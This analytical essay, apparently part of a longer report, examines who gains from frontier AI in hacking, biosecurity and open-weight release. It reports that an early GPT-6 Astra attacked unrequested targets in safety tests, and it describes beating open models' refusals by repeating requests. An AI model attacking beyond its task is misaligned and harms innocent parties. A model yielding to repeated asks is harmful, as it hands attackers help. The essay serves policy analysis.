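Anthropic came close to the strictest level when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It offered the model only to defenders it had chosen, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, which relays an article by Rest of World, puts the first group at roughly 40 technology firms and institutions, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. R Street reports that the programme later grew to 200, before Anthropic paused the rollout because of a federal decision that barred foreign nationals from using its models. This was probably the same restriction that cut off Sumner's access to Fable for a time.

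At the launch, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% of them did not yet have a fix. In an update the following month, it said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand. According to the update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, and they had fixed 75, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, so this share has presumably risen.

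Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did much better. In April it released a version that fixed 271 flaws Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code and has a system that updates most users' browsers automatically, so it could handle every step from the report to the installed fix.

OpenAI has given access to far more people. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026, and by April the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals verify their identity, companies can apply for their staff, and users who want the most permissive models must give further evidence that they work in cyber defence. Lawfare describes this as tiered access to a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with safeguards that vary by tier. Identity checks are better at deterring people who fear arrest than at predicting what someone will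 do, but they allow a volunteer to qualify without working for a large company.

OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the cyber capability level it calls "Critical". Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced requests, so it may refuse a volunteer who wants to check her own code as well as a criminal. OpenAI said on its release page that it planned to widen access and relax the safeguards through Daybreak, another programme for defenders.

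OpenAI's best-known result comes from Codex Security, a tool that scans code. In April, OpenAI credited it with helping to fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's ten thousand, because OpenAI counted fixes and Anthropic counted discoveries. Neither figure measures how many users installed a fix, or how many of the flaws an attacker would otherwise have found.

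### Large firms first

There are good reasons to start with large firms. When Apple fixes a flaw in its phones, more than a billion people can benefit without access to Mythos or any knowledge of security. Large firms also have the staff to deal with thousands of reports. Giving a dangerous model to 40 organisations rather than 40,000 leaves fewer places from which someone might steal it. Admitting small organisations first, only because they are small, would probably protect fewer people.

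But fixes from large firms protect small organisations only where they use the same software. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the world also depends on abandoned programs, badly connected online services and small teams. One attack can work against thousands of weak targets, but each target needs a defence that works for its own systems. A clinic with an up-to-date browser may still use a booking page that a local contractor wrote eight years ago. Apple will never check that page for flaws, and the contractor may have retired.

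Volunteer maintainers are the small group that the programmes have tried hardest to help. Anthropic set aside $4 million to donate to open-source security organisations and let maintainers apply for access. OpenAI offered free scanning to open-source projects. But a volunteer with one free evening a week gains little from 50 more reports of flaws if nobody helps to fix them. Anthropic said in its May update that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had already stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January because of too many worthless reports written with AI.

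Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model through the programme, and donated $4 million. Credits help organisations that already have engineers, but curl may benefit more from a tested fix with each report, or from money to pay someone to review the reports.

AI companies also have to make sure their models don't attack the people they are meant to help. The Next Web, citing AISI's findings, reported that in 29.2% of simulated test runs with some safeguards off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. The simulated victims included open-source maintainers. Vetting users does not prevent such attacks, because the users did not ask for them.

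Small companies have mostly had to rely on their suppliers' fixes, the ordinary versions of the models, and whatever access OpenAI's identity checks allow. Hospitals as a group have fared no better. The companies and institutions that Anthropic named at the launch included no hospitals, although some hospitals will have benefited from fixes to software they buy. An AI model also can't do much for a hospital that knows about a flaw in a medical device but has to wait for the manufacturer to approve the update.

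Poorer countries received the least access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that by June the UK's AISI had access to Mythos, Anthropic had offered it to the European Union, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic had also reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Most other governments had no access, and Developments Today notes that the first round of Glasswing left out most central banks. A central bank in a poor country may run the same operating system as JPMorganChase and so benefit from fixes to it, but nobody with Mythos was examining the payment system the bank had built for itself.

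A Lawfare article by people who helped to invent differential access concludes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call both companies' access programmes important but limited in scope, and want the US government to expand such efforts.

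Giving early access to teams that work for many small organisations at once could reduce the conflict. A single team could examine the booking pages of 200 clinics, write the fixes and help install them, and an AI company would have to vet only that team. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar effort already under way in the British government, whose Government Cyber Coordination Centre is testing frontier models for defence across the public sector. A shared team would cost more than access to a model alone, though, and the clinics would have to trust it with their systems.

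### Crimes committed with ordinary models

Criminals have caused serious harm with ordinary access. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one operator had used Claude Code, its coding assistant, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and some of the demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped with the break-ins and with business tasks such as estimating how much each victim might pay. It seems to have served more as a replacement for accomplices than for any single skill. Anthropic closed the accounts. Its evidence came from its own records of how the operator had used Claude.

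In February 2026, Amazon's security staff described a less capable attacker, a Russian-speaking individual or small group seeking money. The attacker used commercial AI services to plan attacks and write software, and got into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in over 55 countries within about five weeks. In several cases the attacker then reached the victim's internal network, possibly to prepare for ransomware.

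Amazon's evidence is unusually good because its staff found the attacker's own files, including plans that AI had written. The files also show that when a target was better protected or the plan failed, the attacker usually couldn't adapt and moved on to an easier target. This suggests that AI had replaced a lot of technical knowledge, but not the judgement needed when something unexpected happens. The victims mostly lacked basic protection, such as a second check when someone logs in.

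Since then, attackers have obtained better tools. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns about a free program, released in July 2026, that connects AI models to hacking tools and can carry out much of an attack with little human help. Its developer, who said he had made it for authorised security tests, withdrew it in October, but copies remain available. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with little technical expertise attack several targets at once, and that some attackers have gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours.

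ARTEX is particularly good at exploiting systems that get little attention, including supplier portals, employee applications and old services. These resemble the clinic's booking page, which no large firm in an early-access programme has reason to check. The FBI also found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, so withholding Mythos and Astra from the public would not have stopped most of them.

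### How much of the gain went to small groups

The best-known case of AI-assisted hacking involved a state. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state backed the group. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed the victims.

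Such a group could already employ skilled people, so AI probably saved it labour more than it provided missing expertise. Some of the findings Claude reported were also false, so the operators had to check its work. Outside researchers could do little to test Anthropic's account, because the company did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would help others recognise the attack.

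The ARTEX cases involve both criminals and states. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. In a separate case, an attacker exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people at South Korean banks. Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, also used ARTEX, as did Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with China.

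It is hard to say which kind of attacker gained more, partly because the victim counts are uncertain. iAfrica reports that the security company CrowdStrike found Vapor Panda had targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. For Storm-0940, the FBI writes that a compromise at one supplier "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, while iAfrica describes attempted access and at least 162 confirmed victims. In both cases the higher victim count is about 15 times the lower one, and at least part of the difference comes from counting attempts or opportunities as break-ins.

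The reported cases are also a biased sample. AI companies see only how their own models are used, and security companies see mainly their own customers. A careful state group may leave no trace, while the attacker whom Amazon studied left the files where others could find them. Small groups have clearly gained something, but these cases can't establish that they gained more than states did.

The cost of AI should be one limit on small groups, as it was for individuals who wanted to run many agents, but some attackers avoid it by stealing access. The Vanguard USA describes an operation, observed by Amazon in October and November, that stole other people's access to AI models and used it to search for more. Amazon believed with moderate confidence that the activity came from several groups linked to China.

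### What attackers could have done without AI

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says these tools change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the methods attackers use or the weaknesses they look for. The NCSC agrees that they provide no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

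This is compatible with the FBI's warning about people with minimal expertise, because a beginner can gain a lot from methods that every professional already knows. A skilled criminal gains mostly by carrying out more attacks. The official descriptions don't separate these two effects.

The case reports don't show how much AI added to what the attackers could do. Anthropic could see what its customers asked Claude to do, but not what they would have done if Claude had refused. The August operator might have hired help, bought ready-made criminal software or attacked five organisations instead of 17. Amazon based its judgement of the attacker's skill on the attacker's mistakes, which are better evidence, but even an unskilled attacker could have tried common passwords on thousands of devices without AI. To measure AI's contribution, researchers could give some beginners an AI model and others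 only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group got in a simulated network.

A rise in reported AI-assisted attacks doesn't settle the question either. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may be due to organisations recognising more of these attacks after the NCSC published guidance on them that month. Existing criminals may also have switched to AI. For example, if AI-assisted attacks rose from 10 to 100 a month while other attacks fell from 300 to 210, the total would have stayed at 310.

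The most useful finding for small defenders may be that the attackers' targets were ordinary. Early access to Mythos would have done little for someone whose firewall lacked a second login check, which could be added without AI. Haigh likewise says that the tools and standards for protecting organisations already exist. A clinic or small company often lacks somebody with the time to apply them, and attackers are more likely to notice this neglect now that they can try thousands of such systems with little effort.

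## Novices with AI help in biology

The hacking cases don't show what the attackers could have done without AI. In biology, researchers have tried to measure directly how much AI helps. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience work in a real laboratory, and gave about half of them AI. Biology is also where misuse by a few people could do the most damage, because a contagious disease could kill millions after one release. This is why biology figures prominently in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and in Amodei's fear that AI will give ability to people who so far have only the motive.

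### 153 beginners in a laboratory

The participants were mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally stop them from answering dangerous questions. The other 76 participants had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

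Hong and colleagues' main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that could just about be due to chance. Those who succeeded with AI also tended to do so sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group's opinion of AI fell during the trial, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

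The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, was one of two funders. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### What the trial can rule out

The trial did not find that AI helped people complete the core tasks, but only nine people finished, so it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, about nine or ten people in the AI group should have finished instead of four. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

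The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The results are strong evidence that these beginners could not reach a 27% success rate with mid-2025 models in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence against AI doubling a low success rate.

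To learn more from the few successes, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

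How much a 1.4-fold increase would matter depends on an attacker's chance of success without AI. The trial didn't measure that chance because it left out much of what an attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project.

An average can also hide a few exceptional people. Suppose AI makes one beginner in 200 highly capable and does nothing for the rest. A group of 77 would include nobody like that about two-thirds of the time, but a million users would include 5,000 of them. (These numbers are invented.)

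In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. It seems reasonable that the risk would rise less than laboratory skill, since skill is only one of the obstacles to causing an outbreak.

### Wrong advice from older models

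The trial's participants used models that are now well over a year old. A researcher on the trial, writing for METR (2026), noted that four new frontier models appeared during the trial.

A later analysis suggests that this matters a lot. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 article from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on one task in which participants had to make choices on a computer before starting the practical work. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 56 at first seemed to have chosen correctly. But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

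The notebooks suggest that closer to three in five people with a sound plan failed at the practical work, rather than about four in five, as it had first appeared. Many of the others who failed had followed a bad plan, often after bad advice from AI. Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

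These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much better advice could help with this task. Among the 60 people who requested materials,

share who succeeded = share with a workable plan × share of those who then succeeded = 29/60 × 12/29 = 20%

If AI had given all 60 a workable plan and their practical skill had stayed the same, 41% would have succeeded, about twice as many as actually did. A larger gain would require AI to improve their practical work too. Even that estimate may be too high, because people who planned badly may also have been less careful in the laboratory.

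The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to what beginners could do with the models of late 2026. No comparable laboratory trial of those models seems to have appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. METR's author proposes large trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but he thinks finding people who can run such trials is harder than finding the money.

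Britain's AISI has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, published in December 2025, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI also said that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but this is difficult to interpret without knowing how many would have succeeded without AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the people without AI succeeded in growing cells, a task the researchers had expected beginners to find difficult.

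That finding supports *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people get by doing something and can't easily learn from text. The paper argues that biosecurity professionals rely on it too much as a safeguard, since the simplest kinds of misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. Still, few people in the trial had all the skills they needed, even with eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory.

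### Better answers on a screen

AI helps beginners much more with work they can do entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of difficult biology problems. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. With the internet alone, the novices answered about 5% of the questions correctly, and with AI just over 17%. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 compares odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The number of correct answers rose about three and a half times.)

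The novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four question sets where Zhang and colleagues could compare them. On a test of practical virology problem-solving, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score 55% to 61% on the virology test.

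AI gave no advantage in one of the eight sets, where the researchers had given every participant the most important scientific paper. This suggests that AI may sometimes help mainly by finding the right source and explaining it.

These gains may not carry over to a laboratory, for several reasons. A written question usually states the problem clearly, but someone whose experiment has failed may not know what went wrong or what to tell the AI. An early error in the laboratory can waste a week before anyone notices it, whereas an error on a test loses one mark. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, which may be why participants liked YouTube so much. Professionals seem to have had a similar experience. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory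 paperwork and only 1% in the laboratory.

The computer-based results are still a concern. Planning is part of the work, and Rodriguez and colleagues showed that bad plans stopped many people. Laboratory robots could also do some of the practical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes systems in which AI already directs robots through ordinary laboratory procedures. A malicious beginner is unlikely to own such a robot, but some commercial laboratories now run experiments for customers who send in instructions.

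Chan and colleagues also consider who gains most. An organised group may get more use from the same information than a lone person, because it can divide the work among people with different skills. A state's scientists gain less relative to what they could already do, but even a modest improvement could matter more when they have the staff and equipment to use it. People with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. A trial of novices doesn't measure any of these differences. METR's author thinks trials with experts are essential but much harder to run, partly because researchers would need to define success at something nobody has done before.

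### How developers decide

AI companies have had to decide without clear evidence how to release their models. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with such weapons, so it released it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions that year. All three acted before Hong and colleagues' results came out.

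This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty. A filter that proves unnecessary wastes some money and annoys some users, and the company can relax it later. If a company waits for proof that its model helps people make weapons, the proof could be an attack. However, "we could not rule it out" is a very easy standard to meet, since no affordable trial could rule out a small increase in a very rare event.

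Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could give significant help with weapons that already exist. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which could be worse than anything defenders have prepared for. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model, which in practice means protections like those that came with Opus 4, including filters on dangerous answers and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic judged that neither Opus 5 nor the more powerful Mythos 5 had reached CB-2, so outsiders have not seen what the company would do differently if a model did.

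Anthropic said in June that the decision about Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on the threshold's wording, which Anthropic had recently changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from a service that tracks companies' policies, the old version was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new version, a model crosses the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model could help an expert team a lot without replacing its best specialists.

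Outsiders can compare the two wordings and run public tests on the models Anthropic sells. Checking the judgement itself is much harder, because the filters hinder tests of what the underlying model can do and a company has good reasons not to publish its most dangerous results. Hong and colleagues' trial, in which participants used models without the filters in a supervised laboratory and an outside team published the results, offers a way around this. Anthropic and its competitors could agree to regular trials of this kind and state beforehand which results would lead them to add safeguards.

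### Defences that one household can't supply

Most biological defences are collective goods, which protect many people at once, whether or not they helped to pay. A tenant who understands housing law can use it that evening, but even if she learns everything about a new virus, she still can't make a vaccine, test it on thousands of people or find out what is in her city's sewage. That work needs laboratories, equipment, legal authority and steady funding. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

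Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042 is a good test of this claim because his d/acc programme relies heavily on tools that ordinary people own. Some of these tools would make a family safer even if nobody else used them. For example, the family could filter the air at home or leave a restaurant when a pocket tester beeps. An AI assistant could help them choose a filter of the right size and understand the tester's result.

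But a household's own precautions do little to stop an epidemic. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. A simple estimate of the number after some people take precautions is

2.5 × (1 − share who take precautions × reduction in how many people they infect)

If 5% of people take perfect precautions, each case still leads to about 2.4 new ones. If 60% do, as in Buterin's story, the number falls to exactly 1, and the epidemic stops growing. With precautions that are only half as effective, 60% brings it down to 1.75, so the disease keeps spreading. Buterin's story works because filters and ventilation have already reduced transmission. If they had cut the starting number in half, to 1.25, the same imperfect precautions would bring it to about 0.9 and end the epidemic. Those filters would mostly have to be in schools, offices and trains, where a family can't install them.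 (Apart from Buterin's 60%, the numbers are invented.)

His other tools also depend on institutions. Somebody has to identify the virus before the testers can get an update. In the story, wastewater monitoring had helped to stop two earlier outbreaks, which requires access to sewers and a laboratory that keeps working in years without outbreaks. The instructions for the vaccine are free, but people make it with equipment from a modern medical facility. Open instructions could still be very valuable to a hospital in a country that would otherwise be last in line for doses, but they would do less for someone in a village without a hospital.

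Buterin says the leading vaccine projects are proprietary, and that avoiding central control makes it harder to earn money in the usual ways. He therefore considers decentralised funding for public goods essential. One method he has worked on is quadratic funding, which adds money from a shared pool to people's donations and gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts. A hundred people who give $1 each can attract far more from the pool than one person who gives $100. Buterin also reports a common criticism that such schemes turn into popularity contests and neglect work that few people see. Sewage monitoring would probably be neglected in this way.

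AI can still help defenders who already have laboratories, including small ones. Homeland Security Newswire mentions Radical Numerics, a start-up that says its model can identify both natural and AI-designed pathogens without an internet connection. A regional hospital might be able to use such a model without sending samples to a national centre. The AI would add expertise to the laboratory the hospital already has, much as the tenant gained most when she already had photographs of the flat.

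Screening orders for synthetic DNA relies much more openly on central control. Companies that make DNA check what was ordered and who ordered it. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point because it is where a digital design becomes physical. But screening works poorly if an attacker can go to a company that doesn't check, so it needs a rule that covers every supplier. Homeland Security Newswire lists a November 2026 report in *Science* that the United States had imposed new rules on such orders, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. AI may also make screening harder. Many systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that they may miss designs that look different but work the same way.

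### Who loses when AI refuses to answer

Restricting dangerous biological knowledge is easier to justify than restricting the other knowledge in these cases, because very few people need it, the worst outcome is extremely severe, and the defences are slow and expensive. But the existing filters seem weak. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts said several chatbots had given them detailed advice on making such weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. That reply is only partly convincing, because the computer-based study suggests that AI can greatly help novices with material they could in principle have found online.

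In that study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty. The participants were answering test questions, not asking for a weapon, so this doesn't show that the safeguards would have failed against an attacker. But it suggests that filters have trouble detecting danger when each question looks like ordinary science.

A stricter filter would catch more of these questions but would also block more scientists. Someone developing a vaccine has to ask how a virus escapes the immune system, and an attacker might ask the same thing. SFist reports that some scientists fear tighter limits could hold back medical discoveries, including new drugs. Nobody seems to have measured how much research is lost this way. AI companies could help by publishing how often their filters block verified researchers and how long it takes to correct a mistake.

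Staged access would make restrictions less of a hindrance to legitimate researchers. In eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety says that a biologist at MIT should be able to ask about dangerous viruses, but that someone who just opened an account should not. Google plans something similar with the UK's new laboratory, which may get trusted access to Google's frontier models.

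The biologist at MIT is easy to verify, though. A large drug company can assign someone to complete the forms, while a three-person start-up or a university in a poor country may wait months or never qualify. The restriction would then widen the gap between large and small research groups, which is the opposite of what differential empowerment is meant to do. An independent body that verified researchers once for all AI companies could reduce this burden. But no system of this kind would reliably stop an insider like Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher, who would probably have qualified for access.

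Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI instead give plausible but wrong answers to dangerous questions. They argue that an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a false answer can lose weeks of work. But a scientist wrongly flagged by the filter would lose that time too. Scientists can report a refusal or apply for access, but they may never find out that an answer was deliberately false. If researchers knew that companies did this, they would have reason to doubt every answer about infectious disease, including the ones they need in an outbreak.

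## Releasing model weights to everyone

Filters, identity checks and staged access work only while an AI company runs the model on its own computers. The company can then read a question, refuse to answer it or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this control by publishing the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without permission.

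Letting only approved people download a model is hard to sustain. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts releases into six levels from fully closed to fully open, and warns that people who receive a downloadable model can pass the files on. In 2022, somebody leaked the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after the company let people use it online, before it had published the weights.

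### What a small user gains

Privacy matters most to people who have reason to fear their government. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident with one night to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them and a spy can steal them. An open-weight model on her own laptop sends nothing to anybody, though the police could still seize the laptop with her conversations on it. Running the model herself also doesn't require a credit card from a bank that the AI company trusts, which many people under authoritarian governments can't get.

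A tenant may care more about being able to change the model than about secrecy. Her tenants' association could train an open model further on housing judgments from its own city and keep using that model for as long as the association had a computer to run it on. This partly answers the objection that people don't own the AI agents that act for them.

Users of hosted models can lose access suddenly. When the US government barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic took both models offline for everyone because screening users was so complicated, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Haitham Mengad, who runs a music start-up, realised only then that Fable had become "almost like a drug" for him. Nobody could have taken away a model he had already downloaded. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share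 of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Much of that fall probably came before the order, since open models were also cheaper.

People who download a model can keep using it, but its developer can still stop publishing new ones. Most of the best open models now come from China. In July, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, and many observers took this as a promise of further releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for security and control in the same speech, and thinks China has not yet decided how to balance these with openness. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, people who depend on open models would keep the ones they had, while users of hosted models would get better ones.

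### Safeguards that users can remove

A company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious requests, block dangerous answers with a separate filter and ban users. It can do none of this once the model runs on somebody else's computer. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can often undo this with a little more training.

Some attackers wouldn't need to do that. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past its refusals by repeating the request a few times. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the institute and its US counterpart, found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop the model from attempting attacks either.

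The French company Mistral says its newest open model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Suppose each attempt at a request has that chance of refusal, independently of earlier attempts. The chance that the model complies at least once in 20 attempts is then

1 − 0.966^20 = 50%

Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. A company that hosts a model could notice the repeated requests and close the account, but an attacker who runs the model on a private computer can ask a thousand times without being cut off.

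Releasing a model's weights lets dissidents use it privately, but it gives criminals and governments the same privacy. When Anthropic linked hackers to the Chinese state, it could at least close their accounts. If a secret police force uses an open model to identify protesters in livestreams, the developer has no account to close and may never find out.

A developer also can't correct a mistake. If researchers discover a year after release that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one can keep it.

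### How far open models lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated the lag at three months.

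Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models that were four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure doesn't necessarily mean the lag has grown.

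The lag also depends on whether we compare the models' best attempts or their typical ones. In July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average, however, it reached step 17 of 32, while the best US models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs programs in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average.

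An attacker who can tolerate failed attempts may care more about the best attempt. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds one time in ten, a success costs $500 on average. The $50 is assumed, but it is close to the $46 that AISI estimated for a full-length run with GLM-5.2. Failure is harder to tolerate in a defended network, because each failed attempt may set off an alarm.

### What it costs to run one

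A model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit in fast memory. The amount they take up is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory needed for the weights to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. The table compares three of Mistral's open models at 4 bits. The prices are rough assumptions.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Typical hardware | Price |
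|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, middle version | 8 billion | 4 GB | A good laptop | $1,500 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 64 GB | Four data-centre GPUs | $150,000 |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 1 trillion | About 500 GB | Eight data-centre GPUs | $400,000 |

GPUs are the graphics processors that do most AI computing. The news site NeuronFeed reports Mistral's claim that four can run Medium 3.5, and Mistral's published examples for Large 4 all use eight. These servers exceed the memory requirements in the table because they also have to store the text the model is working on, often for many users at once. Large 4 runs faster because it uses only about 52 billion of its parameters at each step, but all one trillion have to stay in memory because the next step may need different ones.

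The dissident and the tenant can both afford the laptop. The smallest version of Ministral 3, with 3 billion parameters, needs even less computing power. Particle.news' *Mistral 3 Launches With Open-Weight Frontier Model and Edge Suite* reports that the family can run on a graphics chip with as little as 4 GB of memory. A small model can explain a lease or rewrite a letter. Gladstein admits that the models that fit on a phone are too weak for the AI agents activists need, which weakens his case for now. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models' performance within a year. If that still holds, someone with a powerful home computer can now do privately roughly what the best hosted models could do in late 2025.

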